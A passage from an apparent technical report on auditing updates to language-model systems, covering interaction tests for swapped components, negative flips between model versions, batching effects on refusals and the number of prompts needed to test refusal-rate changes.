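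interaction = (gain from the new component with the new model) − (gain from the new component with the old model).

The invented numbers below are success rates for a chat model steered by a value function.

| Situation | Old model, old component | Old model, new component | New model, old component | New model, new component | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken dependency | 80 | 72 | 65 | 81 | 24 |
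| Worse model | 80 | 79 | 65 | 64 | 0 |
| Worse model, better component | 80 | 95 | 65 | 80 | 0 |

In all three rows, the company's success rate falls from 80% to 65% after retuning. In the first row, the refitted value function restores the success rate with the new model but lowers it with the old one, so each model needs its own value function. In the second row, refitting doesn't help.

The third row shows why the swap needs all four combinations. Refitting the value function raises both models' scores by 15 points, perhaps because the engineers trained the new one for longer. The new model is still 15 points worse than the old one with either value function. Without the old model's scores, the new model's return to 80% would look like a successful repair of a stale component.

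Yang, Huang and colleagues tested an original and a chat-tuned draft model on both the base and chat versions of LLaMA 2, which allows a two-by-two comparison that they did not present. With the original draft at temperature 0, the chat model's acceptance rate was 28 points lower than the base model's. The chat-tuned draft raised acceptance by 8 points on the chat model and lowered it by 1 on the base model, narrowing the gap by 9 points. At temperature 1, the gap was 16 points, and the chat-tuned draft narrowed it by 13. Mismatch between the original draft and the chat model therefore seems to explain most of the loss at temperature 1 but only about a third of it at temperature 0. The true share may be higher, because the chat-tuned draft was trained on conversations rather than on this chat model's own answers.

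Ratios are better than differences for comparing speeds and acceptance lengths. Suppose a new draft model raises acceptance length from 3.0 to 3.6 with the old target model and from 2.0 to 2.4 with the new one. Subtracting the gains gives an interaction of −0.2 (0.4 − 0.6), even though acceptance length rises by 20% with both targets.

An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the noise from four results. With 200 separate prompts for each combination, the 24-point interaction in the first row would have a standard error of about 6. Using the same prompts for every combination usually reduces that error. For components that act during training, each combination can require a full training run, so the swap makes sense only after a test that needs less compute has failed.

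Model updates often go live together with a new version of the serving software, so the tester should also run the old model and old component on the new software as a control. If the result changes in that run, retuning can't be the cause. This control would have helped explain the fall in acceptance that Verma saw after the SGLang version changed.

### Negative flips

Averages can hide failures even when a test measures the right thing. If a model's score on 1,000 prompts rises from 800 to 820, the change may have fixed 20 answers and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 100. Paired testing distinguishes these cases by giving both systems the same prompts and comparing the results one by one. A *negative flip* is a prompt that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines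 the negative flip rate as the share of the old system's correct answers that the new system gets wrong. Other papers divide by the total number of prompts, which gives a lower figure.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured flips between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 test items 50 times, for 135,000 answers in total. They counted an item as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a significance test. The table shows some of the results.

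| Update and test | Change in average, points | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, hard mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

These changes are not noise. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the 95th percentile for the share of reliably changed items was zero on every test. But they chose tests where the models often answered inconsistently, so the share would probably be lower on easier tests. The updates may also have changed the models far more than preference tuning or safety training would.

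The 3.9-point drop in the last row shrank to 0.04 points under a looser scoring rule that ignores small differences in format. A person might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail. An audit should therefore score answers by the same rules as the software that will read them.

Preference tuning also produces flips. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, tuned Mistral-7B on four datasets and counted a flip whenever a judge preferred the untuned model's answer. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the rates were 20% to 38% for PPO and 32% to 54% for DPO. The rates varied widely with the judge. For DPO on one dataset, the rate was 24% with Llama 3, 40% with GPT-4 Turbo and 56% with a reward model. Some of these flips are ordinary variation, since a judge would also prefer one of two answers from the same model. Zhu and colleagues then added a penalty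 that applies only where training makes an answer worse, which cut the highest GPT-4 Turbo rate from 54% to 28%.

The same method works for a single component. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced the passage search in a question-answering system. On 3,452 questions, the old keyword search found a relevant passage for 1,600 and a newer neural search for 2,959. The new search fixed 1,422 questions and broke 63. Small changes to the old search's settings, tested as a baseline, broke only 20 to 23. An audit could use a similar baseline to estimate how many questions a harmless change would break. On another dataset, some but not all broken searches led to wrong answers from a language model that was kept the same, so counting breaks in one component can overstate the harm to users.

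An audit of a model that samples its answers needs to run each prompt several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, while accuracy reliably improved on 11.0% of questions and reliably fell on 10.3%. A single run at temperature 0 missed 42% of the reliable changes, and about a quarter of the changes it showed were not reliable. The abstract instead says that a quarter of the unchanged questions appeared to change, but the paper's counts put that share at only about 5%. Cacioli estimates that three tries per question would be enough for a reasonably dependable measurement.

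For now, testers still need to mark answers to find flips, although predicting flips without correct answers would take less work. Sheng and Lu tried to do this with signals such as the new model's confidence and the change in its probabilities. They tested updates to open models with up to 9 billion parameters, and no signal worked best across all tasks and updates. On one set of multiple-choice questions, confidence ranked a flipped answer as riskier than an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time, but only when the tester already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Without that knowledge, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance.

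A paired test also needs a rule for passing. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets a limit on an update's negative flip rate, alongside the improvement the developers want. For safety, a company could add a much lower limit on flips where the new system answers a harmful request that the old one refused.

### Refusals under batching

Serving software usually processes several requests in a batch, and the resulting rounding differences can occasionally change an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether batching also changes refusals. The protocol runs the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature 0 and includes ordinary questions as a control. If batching changed the ordinary answers just as often, the effect would not be specific to safety.

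| Study | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone or in batches of up to 32 | 3 small models, 31,410 scored answers | The label changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones |
| More models | 15 models, 127,224 records | Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as ordinary ones |
| Different neighbouring requests | 14,250 records | No overall effect, but the study could reliably detect only 4.7 points or more |
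| Software mode that removes batch effects | 55 answers whose scores had changed before | 22 labels changed in the normal mode and none in the special mode |

The first study suggested that batching affects safety more than other behaviour, but the larger study did not support this. Part of the small effect in the first study was a scoring error. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. In many of the others, the model had refused both times in different words. That lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, although only one person made these judgements.

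Rare changes could still matter if they mostly made answers less safe, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the third study, 28 of 31 changes were towards the unsafe answer, but in the second, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and only 81 the other way. The third study may also have missed an effect, because requests were confirmed to have shared a batch only 22% of the time.

The last study is the most useful for auditing components. The special mode makes vLLM's calculations independent of batch size, and with it on, all 55 answers stayed the same, word for word. A tester could use this mode while swapping components, so that any difference comes from the swap, and then repeat the safety test with production settings. Kadadekar tried it only on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on one version of vLLM and one type of chip.

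The larger study also suggests that an audit could use a simple measurement, how often batching changes a model's text, to decide which models need closer testing. The more often the text changed, the more often the safety labels changed, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. The study detected no relationship between label changes and the type of alignment training, but 15 models are too few to rule one out.

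### How many prompts does a safety test need?

An equivalence test works when the chat model stays the same and only another component changes, such as when a draft model is added. Safety training is supposed to change the chat model's refusals, so the test isn't suitable for comparing the model before and after it.

Suppose the model refuses 80% of harmful requests, and the company wants to show that a new component changes this by less than 3 percentage points. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a component whose effect is at the margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that has no effect. If each version answers different prompts, each one needs

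n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 3,050 prompts.

The first number in the brackets sets the 5% risk. The second gives a 90% chance of ruling out a 3-point rise and a 90% chance of ruling out a 3-point fall, so the chance of ruling out both is about 80%. If the component actually lowered refusals by 1 point, the company would need nearly 5,000 prompts per version for the same chance of passing.

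Pairing, or using the same prompts for both sets of answers, reduces the number of prompts needed. The 0.32 in the formula (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) is how often two unrelated sets of answers would disagree about whether to refuse. With pairing, the company can replace it with the actual rate of disagreement. It then needs about 950 prompts if the rate is 10% and about 480 if it is 5%. The table applies the same formula to three common test sets.

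| Test set | Harmful text prompts | Smallest margin, unpaired | Smallest margin, paired with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 16.6 points | 9.3 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | 7.3 points | 4.1 points |

None of these sets is large enough alone for a 3-point margin. Together they have 1,020 prompts, some of which overlap. That is about a third of what the unpaired test needs but roughly enough for the paired one.

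Exact speculative decoding needs far fewer prompts, because its answers rarely differ from the target's. In Kadadekar's test of a looser acceptance rule at temperature 0, the two versions received different labels on only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts. The formula is unreliable when disagreements are this rare, but a simpler calculation works. If 99 randomly chosen prompts produce no disagreement, then with 95% confidence the true disagreement rate is below 3%, and the refusal rate has changed by less than 3 percentage points.

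The margin should depend on the starting refusal rate. For a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests, a 3-point margin needs only about 370 unpaired prompts per version, but it would allow failures to rise from 2% to almost 5%. A company testing such a model should choose a smaller margin, even though the test will need more prompts.

### Is a separate audit worth the cost?

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of parts. A chat model with a draft model, reference model, reward model, value function and student has six parts, which form 15 pairs. Testing every combination of old and new versions would take 64 set-ups. The company can use the list of dependencies to narrow the 15 pairs to 7. The chat model has a dependency with each of the other five parts, and the value function may also depend on the reward and reference models. Most of these pairs have an easy first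 test, so the company would need the full swap only when that test fails.

A sceptic could argue that it is simpler to refit everything after each update. For draft models this is a good argument, and NVIDIA already does something close to it. But Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that improving one model can make a system worse even after developers retrain every model that depends on it. They identify several ways this can happen:

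- The improved model may discard information that another one needs. An image model could get better at separating cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which would ruin a second model that identifies breeds.
- Its output may be more accurate but too complex for the dependent model to use.
- The dependent model may need more training examples than before.

Each of these failures has a plausible counterpart in language models. A teacher model trained to be brief may leave out steps its student needs, a small draft model may be unable to imitate a more varied target, and a refitted draft model may be trained on too few refusals to learn them. Wu and colleagues' evidence comes from constructed examples and a system that detects cars and pedestrians, so it shows that refitting can fail but not how often it does in chatbots. Refitting a bad reference or teacher model is also too late to help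 once training has finished.

The other objection is that only the finished system matters, so developers should test that and ignore its parts. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), a study of an image-captioning system, supports part of this, since it judges component repairs by their effect on the whole system's output. For components that act on each request, an end-to-end test with production settings should catch most of the harm, provided it measures speed and refusals as well as answer quality. The separate tests would then mainly help engineers find the cause.

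End-to-end tests are much worse at catching problems with references and teachers. A stale reference may produce a model that is better than the last one but not as good as it should have been, and there is no better model to compare it with. Separate checks are therefore most clearly worthwhile for references and teachers. Checking a reference takes one training step, while checking a teacher takes a trial distillation, which makes sense before a long and expensive run but may not before a short one.
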